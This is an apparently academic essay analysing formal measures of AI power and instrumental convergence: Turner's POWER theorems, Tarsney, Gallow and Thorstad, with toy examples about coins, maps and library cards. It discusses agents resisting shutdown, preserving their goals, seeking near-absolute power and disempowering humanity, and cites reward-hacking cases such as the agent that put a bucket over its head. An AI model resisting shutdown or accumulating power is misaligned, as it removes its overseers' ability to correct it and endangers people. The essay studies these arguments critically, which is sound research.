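The hall now dominates the other three states, since in one step the robot can get from the hall to any state it could get to from elsewhere. The kitchen and the study remain unranked relative to each other. Surprisingly, the kitchen doesn't dominate being off. A robot whose goal is to be off gets 9 if it is already off, but only 8.1 if it starts in the kitchen and has to go to the hall first. That one-step delay, for a single unusual goal, is enough to prevent dominance.

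The other remedy is to compare futures only by where the agent ends up, as Tarsney does. The hall, the kitchen and the study then tie, and all three dominate being off. The drawback is that a place one step away counts the same as a place a thousand steps away, which matters a lot only if the agent is impatient. In the examples below, every destination is one step away, so no choice between the remedies is needed.

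### When more is never worse

Take two agents in the same place that differ only in how many coins they have. Suppose that the richer agent can throw away any surplus at no cost, and that no goal concerns the coins themselves. The richer agent can then throw away the difference and follow the poorer agent's best plan. Its feasible set contains the poorer agent's, so for every reward function $R$ and every distribution $\mathcal D$,

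$$V^*_R(\text{richer})\ge V^*_R(\text{poorer})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(\text{richer})\big]\ge \mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(\text{poorer})\big]$$

Since no goal concerns the coins, both agents get the same reward in their starting state. Subtracting that reward doesn't affect the comparison, so POWER satisfies the same inequality.

When both conditions hold, an increase in resource holdings can't lower average optimal value or attainable utility, but it may not raise them either. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra resources could become instrumentally valuable to an AI system, depending on the system and the constraints it operates under.

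Tarsney applies the same idea of imitation to survival. A destroyed agent has only one future left. A surviving agent could bring about that same future by doing nothing, if we assume, as a slight idealisation, that other people would treat an idle agent exactly as they would treat a destroyed one. Under that assumption, survival never shrinks the set of available futures.

### Coins and places to go

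Suppose an agent arrives in a town and chooses one place to stay for good. Going home is free, the cinema and the swimming pool cost 1 coin each, and the theatre costs 2. Each place has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. Leftover coins don't affect the reward, and the agent can throw them away.

From the next step on, the agent collects the same reward in every period, so its average optimal value per period is the expected reward of the best place it can afford. If it can afford $n$ places, this is $n/(n+1)$ for any discount factor. The last three columns of the table give the attainable utility per period for goals that value one place at 1 and every other place at 0.

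| Coins | Places it can choose | Average | Goal: home | Goal: cinema | Goal: theatre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | home | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | home, cinema, pool | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | all four | 4/5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | all four | 4/5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nothing in the table falls as the agent gets richer, as the bridge guarantees, but the measures stop rising at different points. Attainable utility never changes for an agent that only wants to go home. It rises with the first coin for an agent that wants to go to the cinema, and with the second for one that wants to go to the theatre. Average optimal value stops rising at 2 coins because there is nothing left to buy, while resource holdings rise with every additional coin.

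The average also doesn't show how unevenly a gain is spread across goals. A second coin raises the average by 0.05, but it helps only the quarter of goals for which the theatre is the best of the four places. It raises the value for those goals by 0.2 on average.

Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power could make an agent more effective at any goal by widening its options in every direction, though he admits that this is quite an idealisation. The coins in this town don't meet that standard, because an agent with no coins can already be certain of getting home, and more money can't improve its chances. Many real goals are probably like this for at least some resources. For example, a bigger computing budget doesn't help a program that already does its task perfectly.

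### How the bridge fails

Throwing things away is not always free. Large power stations are expensive to stop, so their owners sometimes pay customers to take electricity when demand is low. Suppose the agent in the town can't get rid of leftover coins, and each one reduces its reward by 0.05 in every period. An agent that arrives with three coins always has one more left over than an agent that arrives with two and goes to the same place. The agent with three coins therefore has an attainable utility 0.05 lower for every goal, and its average optimal value is also 0.05 lower.

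Wealth can also change how others behave. Suppose robbers take everything from one in five agents that arrive with three coins, and leave poorer agents alone. An agent with three coins then has four places to choose from 80% of the time and only home otherwise, so its average is 0.8 × 4/5 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.74, less than the 3/4 it would have with a single coin. Disposal solves the problem only if the agent can throw away a coin before the robbers see it.

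A large stock can be a handicap even when trading partners are honest. The economists Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg described a market in which a trader arrives with 20 units of one good and leaves with 4 units of it and 2 units of another. If she throws away half her stock before trading opens, she leaves with 5 units of each, because her good is scarcer and fetches a much higher price. This doesn't contradict the bridge, because a trader who arrives with 20 units can throw away 10 and so is no worse off than one who arrives with 10. She loses that option once trading opens with all 20 units on offer.

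The condition on goals can fail too. An agent that wants to own nothing does worse with three coins until it has given them away, and one that wants never to have owned anything can't make up the loss at all. Goals that value keeping coins break the condition in the other direction. Suppose a modeller treats "at home with one coin" and "at home with no coins" as separate states with independent random rewards. An agent with two coins can then reach 8 different states by choosing where to go and how many leftover coins to keep, and an agent with three can reach 12. The third coin raises the average from 8/9 to 12/13, although it buys nothing. Holdings and average optimal value rise together in that model, but only because the modeller has assumed that goals depend as much on leftover coins as on where the agent lives.

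### Knowledge without coins

Suppose an agent has two coins but knows of nowhere to go except home. Unless it finds the other places, the coins are of no use to it. Its score is 1/2 on the version of POWER that Turner and colleagues define for bounded agents. If someone hands it a map, that score rises to 4/5, although it still has two coins. Ordinary POWER is 4/5 both before and after it gets the map.

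Ignorance can also shrink the feasible set, if the set includes only plans the agent could carry out with the information it has. Suppose two unmarked doors lead to the pool and to home, and each door locks behind whoever goes through it. If the agent doesn't know which door is which, either door gives it a 50% chance of reaching each place, and its average optimal value is 1/2. Once it knows, it can choose where to go, and the average is 2/3.

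Tarsney argues that free information can add to the probability distributions over outcomes available to an agent but can't remove any, because the agent can always act as it would have acted without the information. This is another imitation argument, and it has a similar weakness. Someone who learns a gangster's name can decide not to use it, but can't unlearn it, and may be in danger for as long as the gangster knows they have learned it.

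### A library card

The town library is free to anyone with a card. Nobody can sell a card, because it carries its owner's name, so it adds nothing to resource holdings. An agent with a card and no coins can choose between home and the library, which gives it an average optimal value of 2/3. An agent with one coin and no card can choose among home, the cinema and the pool, which gives it an average optimal value of 3/4.

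Neither feasible set contains the other. The coin is better for an agent that wants to see a film, and the card is better for one that wants to read. Oberman illustrates this with a wealthy but housebound person and a poor but mobile one. Average optimal value is higher for the coin here, but only because of the distribution of rewards.

To see this, suppose the library's reward is always $c$ and the other rewards stay as they were. The agent with the card goes home when home is worth more than $c$, and otherwise goes to the library, so its average is

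$$c\cdot c+\int_c^1 x\,dx=\frac{1+c^2}{2}$$

At $c=1$ this is 1, so the card's value is well above the coin's 3/4. The ranking changes at $c\approx0.71$, although the town, the prices and the agent's options are the same on both sides of that point.

The ranking also depends on how different the places are. If a second cinema showing the same films replaces the pool, a sensible model gives the two cinemas the same reward. The coin then offers only two places that differ, so its average falls to 2/3, the same as the card's.

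Someone who wanted to rescue resource holdings could put a price on the card and count it as part of the agent's wealth. No single price works, even with the original independent rewards:

| Coins the agent already has | Average with one more coin | Average with the card instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 5/6 |

Wealth would rank these situations as the average does only if the card were worth less than one coin to an agent with no coins, exactly one coin to an agent with one, and more than one coin to an agent with two. Adding up prices can't reproduce an asset's value, because that value depends on what the agent can already do. A price may still be a fair approximation over a limited range, which could be wide in a rich economy with many things for sale.

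### Where a complete ranking comes from

As the number of items grows, pairs that the dominance order can't rank, like the coin and the card, soon outnumber the pairs it can. Suppose there are ten passes, each of which opens a different place. They can make up 1,024 collections, which gives 523,776 pairs of collections, and the dominance order ranks only 58,025 of those pairs, or about 11%. With twenty passes it ranks fewer than 1%. The problem is smaller for someone judging a single change, because gaining a pass and losing nothing always counts as a gain. But most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney thinks such gaps limit what anyone can predict about an agent whose goals are unknown.

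Economists have worked on the same problem for menus, meaning sets of options from which someone will later choose. An obvious method is to rank menus by their number of options. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) gives this method some support by showing that it is the complete ranking whose implied choices come closest overall to the containment order. With independent and identically distributed rewards, average optimal value gives the same ranking when the agent has a free choice of places, since $n/(n+1)$ rises with $n$. So this distribution is a defensible default for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals. But containment does not rank the coin against the card, so the result is no evidence that counting ranks those two correctly.

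According to *Closure operators* (2022), the economist David Kreps proposed in 1979 that people value the flexibility of a larger menu because they are unsure what they will eventually choose. Kreps showed that a complete ranking of menus needs only two properties to fit this explanation. Adding options must never make a menu worse, and if adding some options doesn't improve a menu, adding them must not improve any larger menu that contains it. Anyone whose preferences have both properties ranks menus as if by listing several possible future tastes, finding the value of the best item on the menu for each taste, and adding up those values. The total is average optimal value, apart from a scaling factor, with the list of tastes as the distribution of goals.

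Kreps's result supports the form of average optimal value, because so many reasonable rankings have that form. For the same reason, the form alone determines very little about which states rank higher. Two people who rank the card and the coin in opposite orders can both satisfy the two conditions, and each can produce a distribution of goals that supports their ranking. When a paper reports that one of two incomparable states gives an agent more power, that result depends on the chosen distribution, and readers need a reason to accept it.

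*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) replaces averaging with a set of rules for combining a person's ability to attain each possible goal, measured from 0 to 1, into a single power score. Every goal still counts equally, but under one rule, shifting ability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This favours reliably attaining a few goals over having a fair chance at many. Summing the squares of the abilities is one method that follows this rule.

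Comparing a voucher with a raffle ticket shows the effect. The voucher guarantees its owner entry to the cinema. The ticket's owner names either the cinema or the pool and gets in seven times in ten; otherwise she goes home. Either owner can also choose to go home for certain. With uniform random rewards, average optimal value is 0.667 for the voucher and 0.675 for the ticket, so the ticket is slightly better. With squares, the voucher scores 1 for the cinema and 0 for the pool, while the ticket scores 0.49 for each, or 0.98 in total, so the voucher is slightly better. (Going home adds the same amount to both totals.) Someone who cares about planning ahead might prefer squares, while someone choosing for a stranger with unknown tastes might prefer the average. The dominance order ranks neither the voucher nor the ticket above the other, because a film lover does better with the voucher and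 a swimmer with the ticket.

### The cases side by side

The table below applies each measure to changes in the town. A cell has a single number if the change doesn't affect that measure. "Housebound" means the agent can no longer leave home. In the last two rows, the agent pays the library a coin for its card.

| Change | Feasible set | Coins held | Average optimal value | Attainable utility: home | Attainable utility: theatre |
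|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains a first coin | grows | 0 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Gains a second coin | grows | 1 → 2 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Gains a third coin | same | 2 → 3 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Gains a third coin where robbers strike one time in five | shrinks | 2 → 3 | 0.80 → 0.74 | 1 | 1 → 0.8 |
| Gets a map, having known only the way home | grows, counting only places it knows | 2 | 0.50 → 0.80 | 1 | 0 → 1 |
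| Becomes housebound | shrinks | 3 | 0.80 → 0.50 | 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Receives a library card as a gift | grows | 0 | 0.50 → 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Buys a card, library's reward random | neither contains the other | 1 → 0 | 0.75 → 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Buys a card, library's reward always 1 | neither contains the other | 1 → 0 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

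## Whether goal-directed agents seek what each measure counts

Coins, maps and library cards increase what an agent can do, but it usually has to do something to get them. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Money, advanced technology and greater intelligence would all widen its options, but pursuing any of them would delay the milk. Predictions about how AI agents will behave depend on which actions are optimal for most goals, and an action can raise a measure of power without being one of them.

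### How often an action is optimal

Turner and colleagues define the *optimality probability* of an action as the chance that it is optimal when the goal is a random draw from $\mathcal D$:

$$\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(s,a,\gamma)=\Pr_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[\text{some optimal policy for }R\text{ takes action }a\text{ in state }s\big]$$

If two actions tie for best, both count as optimal, so the probabilities in a state can add up to more than 1. The measure leaves out the size of an action's advantage, so a goal for which the action is barely best counts as much as one for which every alternative is far worse.

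In the eight-state example, the agent at the junction can go left, go right or shut down. Suppose rewards are independent and uniform. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 0 picks whichever of the three next states has the highest reward, so each action is optimal with probability 1/3. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the probabilities approach 47% for going right, 29% for going left and 24% for shutting down. Going right is exactly twice as likely to be optimal as shutting down because the right room has two places to stay and shutdown is only one. Going left is slightly more likely to be optimal than shutting down because the agent can also alternate between two states on the left.

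Proposition 6.9 extends the comparison to most members of every orbit, in the permutation-counting sense. Suppose the futures available after taking action $a$ in state $s$ contain a copy of those available after taking action $a'$ there. If the agent can't return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then $a$ leads to at least as much expected POWER for most members of the orbit. The optimality result instead requires that no other action in $s$, except those with exactly the same effects as $a$ or $a'$, can lead to a state reachable after $a$ or $a'$. Then $a$ is at least as likely as $a'$ to be optimal for most members. Both results hold at every discount factor.

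Going right and going left meet all these conditions, and the swap of left and right rewards used to compare POWER also works for optimality. The swap argument depends on the condition about other actions. If a third door opened directly onto the lower right state, the swap would still turn a goal of being in the lower left state into a goal of being in the lower right state, but the third door would be the quickest way there, so going right would not be optimal for the new goal.

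Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover shutdown here, even though shutdown looks like the easiest case. An agent that shuts down is in its permanent state from the next step on, while an agent that goes right spends a step in the entry state first, so no future on the right matches the shutdown future. This difference can matter a lot to an impatient agent. In the building with a dead end behind one door and a corridor to two more dead ends behind the other, rewards of 0, −1, −10, −100 and −1,000 can be assigned to the five states, including the starting one, in 120 ways. At $\gamma=0.5$, the immediate dead end is better in 70 of them and the corridor in 50, because a very low reward in the corridor can outweigh the benefit of choosing between the dead ends beyond it. Thorstad therefore overstates the theorem's scope by presenting it as covering shutdown at every discount factor.

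### Patient agents and dead ends

If the agent in that building cares only about its long-run average reward, the corridor is the better choice in 80 of the 120 cases. Theorem 6.13, which covers such agents, compares two sets of long-run patterns. A pattern is the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and the patterns in the two sets share no states with any other pattern that is uniquely best for some goal. Then, for most members of every orbit, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller to contain an optimal pattern. States that the agent only passes through don't affect the comparison.

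A corollary compares staying in one particular state forever with doing anything else. If the agent could stay forever in at least one other state, then for most members of every orbit, the alternatives are at least as likely to be optimal as staying. If there are two or more other such states, the reverse claim is false. Shutdown is one such state. Another is "game over" in Pac-Man, where the player can reach thousands of other final situations by avoiding the nearest ghost. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

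The corollary applies equally to shutdown and to a robot idling in the centre of a room, so it doesn't depend on anything especially bad about being off. Neither tends to be the best place to stay forever, although the robot may pass through the centre of the room and can't pass through shutdown. If there are 1,000 other places to stay and rewards are independent and identically distributed, shutdown is the best final state for one goal in 1,001, the same share as for every other place. The strength of the result therefore depends on how many separate resting places the model includes, and Thorstad's Dreamland challenges it on this point.

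### A detour that most goals skip

Theorem 6.13 is about where patient agents end up, but their first step may still take them to a state with less POWER. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the action leading to the higher-POWER state is optimal with probability only 1/3.

A mountain trail gives the same numbers. A walker at the trailhead can go to a hut or to a village. The trail continues from the hut to the village and from the village to the coast, and she can never turn back. She can stay for good in any of the three places, whose rewards are independent and uniform. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the hut's POWER is 3/4, because she can still choose among all three places, and the village's is 2/3. But she should go to the hut only if it has the highest reward. Otherwise she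 would leave it for the village anyway, so going straight there saves a step.

| Best place for the walker | Share of goals | Best first step | Average effect of going to the hut instead of the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1/3 | Hut | gains 1/4 on every later step |
| Village or coast | 2/3 | Village | loses 3/8 of one step's reward, once |

Averaged over all goals, the gain is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 per step, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. The loss disappears from the long-run average because it happens only once. At $\gamma=0.99$, a walker who likes the hut best gains about 25 in total by going there, and one who doesn't loses about 0.4. The hut has the higher mean optimal value because the large gains for a minority of goals outweigh the small losses for the majority, but the village is better for a larger share of goals.

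The mean would be the right guide for a walker who had to take the first step before learning her goal. The agents in these theorems already know their goals, and most of them don't need the extra option. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version of the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. In the trail example, a walker bound for the coast does better by going to the hut than by staying at the trailhead forever, but worse than by going to the village, so whether going to the hut promotes her goal depends on which alternative it is compared with.

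The detour remains even under the strict comparison by containment. From the hut, the walker can end up anywhere she could from the village. Tarsney proves that when one set of outcomes contains another in this way, an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose the larger set. The two results are consistent because he counts only final outcomes. His agent prefers the hut for one third of goals. For the other two thirds it is indifferent and tosses a coin, so it goes to the hut with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. On the same map, even the slightest penalty for delay reduces that probability to 1/3.

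### Coherent preferences

Turner has also connected these counts to coherence arguments. Preferences between lotteries are coherent if they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which make them equivalent to maximising the expectation of some utility function. The function is unique up to its zero point and scale, neither of which affects what is optimal. Relabelling the outcomes in a coherent preference ordering produces another coherent ordering, whose utility function is the original one with the same relabelling. The orbit of a preference ordering therefore matches the orbit of its utility function one for one, and the same proportion of each favours power.

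Suppose an agent would rather be off than in a red room, would rather be in the red room than in a blue one, and is indifferent between the red room and an even gamble on the other two outcomes. Relabelling the three outcomes gives six possible orderings. A room ranks first in four of them, and being off ranks first in two. So in environments that the theorems cover, learning that an agent is coherent is some evidence that it would rather stay on, provided there is no reason to think some of these orderings more likely than others.

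The evidence vanishes if preferences can be about entire histories of actions and observations. Suppose an agent in a predictable world picks one of two actions at each of ten steps, and one of the two actions at the first step switches it off. If the model formally lets the agent go on picking actions that no longer do anything, 512 of the 1,024 histories begin with switching off and 512 begin with staying on, so relabelling histories favours neither. If the model instead ends the history at shutdown, the agent is just as coherent, but only one history begins with switching off and 512 begin with staying on, so the count favours staying on again.

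### Agents that do not optimise

The theorems so far assume an agent that finds the best policy for its goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces this assumption with a much weaker one. It covers any decision procedure with a setting, such as a utility function, a reward function used in training or the position of a dial. The procedure is *retargetable* from outcomes $A$ to outcomes $B$ if one fixed permutation turns every setting that makes $A$ more likely than $B$ into one that makes $B$ more likely than $A$. If this holds, then in every orbit (a set of settings that permutations turn into one another), at least as many settings make $B$ more likely than $A$ as make $A$ more likely than $B$. If $n$ permutations all do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, at least $n$ times as many settings make $B$ more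 likely.

A simplified Pac-Man has three final outcomes: the player dies, eats an apple or eats a cherry. An agent that assigns these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order prefers death in two of the six possible orders and fruit in the other four. An agent that picks its worst outcome also chooses death in two orders and fruit in four, so a procedure can be retargetable without being good at achieving goals. A procedure that chooses death under every setting isn't retargetable.

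Even choosing one of the three outcomes at random meets the condition, because the agent then survives two times in three at every setting, although it isn't choosing outcomes in order to survive. In the paper's title, "tend to seek power" therefore means that most settings lead to outcomes that require staying alive, which is weaker than the ordinary meaning of seeking. Choosing a random outcome also differs from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel randomly.

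Whether a retargetable procedure tends to keep the player alive depends heavily on what its setting controls. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five actions at the start. Suppose that all of them except climbing down the ladder were fatal. If changing the setting can redirect the procedure from climbing down to each of the other four first actions, at least four times as many settings would lead to a fatal action as to climbing down. If the setting instead retargets the procedure among distant outcomes, it would mostly climb down, since nearly all of those outcomes require the player to be alive.

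Turner and Tadepalli also treat a training algorithm as a decision procedure whose setting is the reward function. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the game's first room, so changing the reward could not make it go elsewhere. An algorithm that explores the neighbouring rooms might learn to stay for a key when keys are worth more than swords. If the two rewards were swapped, it would then learn to leave for a sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, because much of an algorithm's usefulness comes from its ability to train systems for many tasks. This is plausible, and it answers the objection that real systems are never optimal, but not the objection to counting every setting equally.

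### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow asks what one could predict about Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are chosen at random. He gives every way the world might turn out an independent random value, with the same mean and a symmetric spread. Each possible world includes what Sia does as well as what she gets, so different acts never have the same result. He includes her acts because a machine calculating the digits of pi might dislike taking time off to disempower humanity, and he thinks a model shouldn't rule that out in advance.

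Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow finds three such biases, none of them toward resource acquisition, self-preservation, cognitive enhancement or better technology.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the values are normally distributed, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_W P(W)^2}$, where $P(W)$ is the probability that the act leads to world $W$. This is 1 for an act with a certain result, 0.71 for a coin toss between two results and 0.5 for an even lottery over four. Averaging over several random values pulls the expected utility towards the mean, so an uncertain act is less likely to have the highest expected utility. Sia chooses these three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, as in Gallow's illustration. The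 effect is modest, and it may make an agent less likely to choose self-improvement, since it can't fully predict what it will do once it is smarter.

Sia's second bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between $a$ and $b$, and changing her desires would make her choose $a$. If she keeps them, she gets the higher of two random values. If she changes them, she gets a single random value, that of the separate world "$a$ after changing". With identically distributed values, she therefore keeps her desires two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. On their view, abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to it. That is persuasive about goals that simply lapse, but in Gallow's case Sia compares the two futures by the desires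 she has when she decides.

The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If Sia sees one prize a day for five days and can take only one, she takes the first with probability 1/5 and otherwise waits. This is true whether she commits to a complete plan at the start or works backwards from what she expects to choose later.

However, a bias towards more choices does not always favour survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so a Sia who commits to a plan will probably play. The example works because the safe option leaves her alive but with nothing further to decide. Real agents that stay alive usually have plenty left to decide, so in practice the bias will often favour survival.

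Gallow's result that Sia, an agent with random desires, is equally likely to prefer either of two plans is compatible with a strong tendency to acquire resources first. Suppose she can take a free item now, or earn a coin and then choose one of nine items. If all ten plans have certain results, each is best with probability 1/10, so earning the coin is the right first step for 90% of random desires, even though she prefers any particular one of the nine purchases to the free item only half the time. The tendency weakens if acquiring resources makes results less predictable. If each purchase is an even lottery over four different outcomes and values are normally distributed, the free item is the best choice for about 24% of desires instead of 10%.

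Gallow is right that acquiring resources doesn't have an advantage in every decision. But his three biases don't show that it lacks one in the decisions that matter, because acquisition can inherit the bias towards more choices. Whether it does depends on conditions such as the cost of the coin and how long the agent has to spend it.

Gallow's assumption that the values are independent is also a strong one. Nearly every goal a person can describe gives similar futures similar values. An agent that wants paperclips would value a world with a million of them almost as much as a world with a million and one. Gallow assumed independence to avoid assuming anything about Sia's desires, but this excludes most of the goals that the original argument was about.

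### Larger sets and near-absolute power

Tarsney also starts from ignorance about goals, but he assumes less. His random agent has a utility function from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function and almost never produces complete indifference. The values of different outcomes need not be independent. He then considers an agent choosing between two sets of available lotteries over final outcomes:

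| Relation of the larger set to the smaller | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Contains it | is more likely than not to choose the larger set |
| Contains it with room to spare in every direction | chooses the larger set with certainty |
| Contains a relabelled copy of it | is at least as likely to choose the larger set |
| Contains a relabelled copy with room to spare in every direction | is more likely than not to choose the larger set |

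"Room to spare" means that the agent could take any lottery in the smaller set or its copy, shift a little probability from any outcome the lottery includes to any other, and stay within the larger set. Without this margin, containing a relabelled copy may give the larger set no advantage, because its extra options may appeal only to agents that would have chosen it anyway.

Gallow's complaint that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial partly applies to the first two rows, since the proofs are short. Tarsney answers that the results in those rows also predict that agents will make sacrifices for power. Suppose an agent can either take a position worth 0.8 to it for certain or gamble on reaching one worth 0.9, with a small risk of its worst outcome, worth 0. It will gamble if the risk is below 1/9. An agent facing a choice like the one in the second row will always accept some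 risk, whatever its goal.

When neither set contains the other, even in relabelled form, we may be unable to predict an agent's choice without knowing more about its goals. In Tarsney's example, an agent can either rule out one outcome or triple the odds of one. Which it is more likely to choose depends on whether most agents are easy or hard to please, which his assumptions don't specify.

The problem shrinks for an agent that could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes every outcome the alternatives offer, so it is at least as good as any of them for any goal, apart from the cost of getting it. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it can already expect. Suppose an agent has no influence over which of ten equally likely outcomes occurs, and that good outcomes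 are worth 1 and bad ones 0. If only one outcome is good, the agent would accept up to a 90% risk of a bad outcome in return for absolute power. If nine are good, it would accept at most a 10% risk.

Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about agents with a realistic chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world of many competitors, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things. He also considers agents with a direct aversion to seeking power. If agents can have such an aversion, no result holds with certainty, because the aversion could be arbitrarily strong. But Tarsney thinks the weaker tendencies might survive, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction.

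### How strong a thesis the risk argument needs

Thorstad grants that agents may often find power useful and asks whether this supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He thinks that Turner and colleagues mainly support a different claim, that an agent whose goals would disempower people is likely to resist shutdown. That claim is a reply to people who say we could just switch a dangerous machine off, but it doesn't show that the machine would have dangerous goals.

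One could argue that an agent best keeps its options open by taking resources from people. Thorstad replies, following Gallow, that a future without people might offer an agent fewer choices, since other agents force decisions on it. An agent can also value options without valuing them above everything else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about nation states, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in other states.

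This is a sound objection to moving directly from the theorems to catastrophe, but Thorstad may be asking for more than the risk argument needs. In the version he sets out to answer, Joe Carlsmith claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways. A single sufficiently capable system might be enough, even if a wide range of others did not seek such power. Tarsney similarly argues that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. A defender of the weaker claim still has to explain which systems will have such goals and why.

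### Which goals training produces

Counting all goals equally can mislead, by an amount that depends on how well training works. Suppose an agent has 1,000 places to stay besides shutdown. If all goals count equally, shutdown is best for about 0.1% of them. If developers can train systems to accept shutdown and succeed nine times in ten, shutdown is best for at least 90% of the goals that trained systems end up with.

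Thorstad notes that a system can be misaligned but harmless, for example if it slightly overvalues green tea. The argument requires a more severe failure, something like *catastrophic underweighting*, where a system gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of people, or *rapid swamping*, where it values some other goal so highly that achieving it outweighs that harm. His examples of faulty training are much milder. One agent lost reward for every tomato it saw that needed water, so it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys but ignored the chests. He expects such errors to become rarer and narrower as systems learn from a wider range of situations.

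He also points to language models' understanding of human instructions. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cure for cancer, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a system need not take a badly worded goal literally, but weaker evidence of what it would do with real tools over a long task, since a model can describe the right action in conversation even if training hasn't made it act that way.

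The key collector also suggests that training failures don't resemble random draws. In training, keys were useful because they opened chests, and the agent came to value them for their own sake. If this happened with money or computing time, a system would accumulate them even when they didn't help with its other goals. Equal counting doesn't account for this possibility because it gives a desire to hoard money the same weight as a desire to get rid of it.

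## Power over other agents

Each of the measures so far describes only one agent, so none of them shows whether a system that hoards money leaves other people with less.

Suppose two agents, Ana and Ben, arrive in the town with the cinema and the theatre, and every place has room for both. Each has one coin, so each has an average optimal value of 3/4. If Ana takes Ben's coin, hers rises to 4/5 and his falls to 1/2. Suppose instead that each has two coins but knows only the way home, and Ana finds a map. On the version of POWER for bounded agents, her score rises from 1/2 to 4/5, while Ben's stays at 1/2. Ana's score rises by 0.30 when she finds the map but by only 0.05 when she robs Ben, so someone who watched only her score would worry more about the map, even though only the theft reduces Ben's power.

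Ana can also show Ben the map, and then both score 4/5. She can't share the coins like this, because the pair have two between them before and after the theft, and whatever one gains the other loses. Their abilities still don't add up to a fixed total. The theft lowers the sum of their averages from 1.5 to 1.3, because Ben's only coin gave him more options than a second coin gives Ana. The total stock of some resources can also grow. Someone who builds a solar panel can gain energy without taking any from a neighbour, though the panel may stand on land the neighbour wanted.

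An agent's options may also depend on what another agent does. If the theatre has one free seat, either Ana or Ben can go, but not both. A measure of Ana's power here has to specify how Ben behaves.

### POWER in games

Jacob Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 post with Turner, holds the other players' behaviour fixed and asks how well one player could do in response. The setting is a *Bayesian game*. Each player $i$ learns its own goal $t_i$, all players act once at the same moment, and each receives a reward $r_i$ that depends on its goal and on everyone's actions. A player's POWER is the best expected reward it could get against the strategies the others are actually using, averaged over the goals it might have:

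$$\text{POWER}_i=\mathbb E_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i}\;\mathbb E\big[r_i(t_i,a_i,a_{-i})\,\big|\,t_i\big]\Big]$$

Here $a_i$ is the player's own action and $a_{-i}$ is the other players' actions. Turner first considered measuring what a player could enforce even if everyone else did their best to stop it, but decided this wasn't quite right.

The main result is that in *constant-sum games*, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, $c$, the players' POWERs add up to at least $c$. The sum is exactly $c$ only at a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already doing the best it can for each of its possible goals. This is because each player's POWER is at least as large as its expected reward, and the expected rewards add up to $c$. Any excess is reward that players miss through their own mistakes.

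For example, suppose Ana and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ana wins 1 if the sides match, and Ben wins 1 if they differ.

| Ana shows heads | Ben shows heads | Ana's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

When Ana stops favouring heads, her own POWER doesn't change, but Ben's falls because he can no longer exploit her habit. In Stavrianos's example, two chess beginners each have the power to win because either could beat the other by playing perfectly, although they can't both win.

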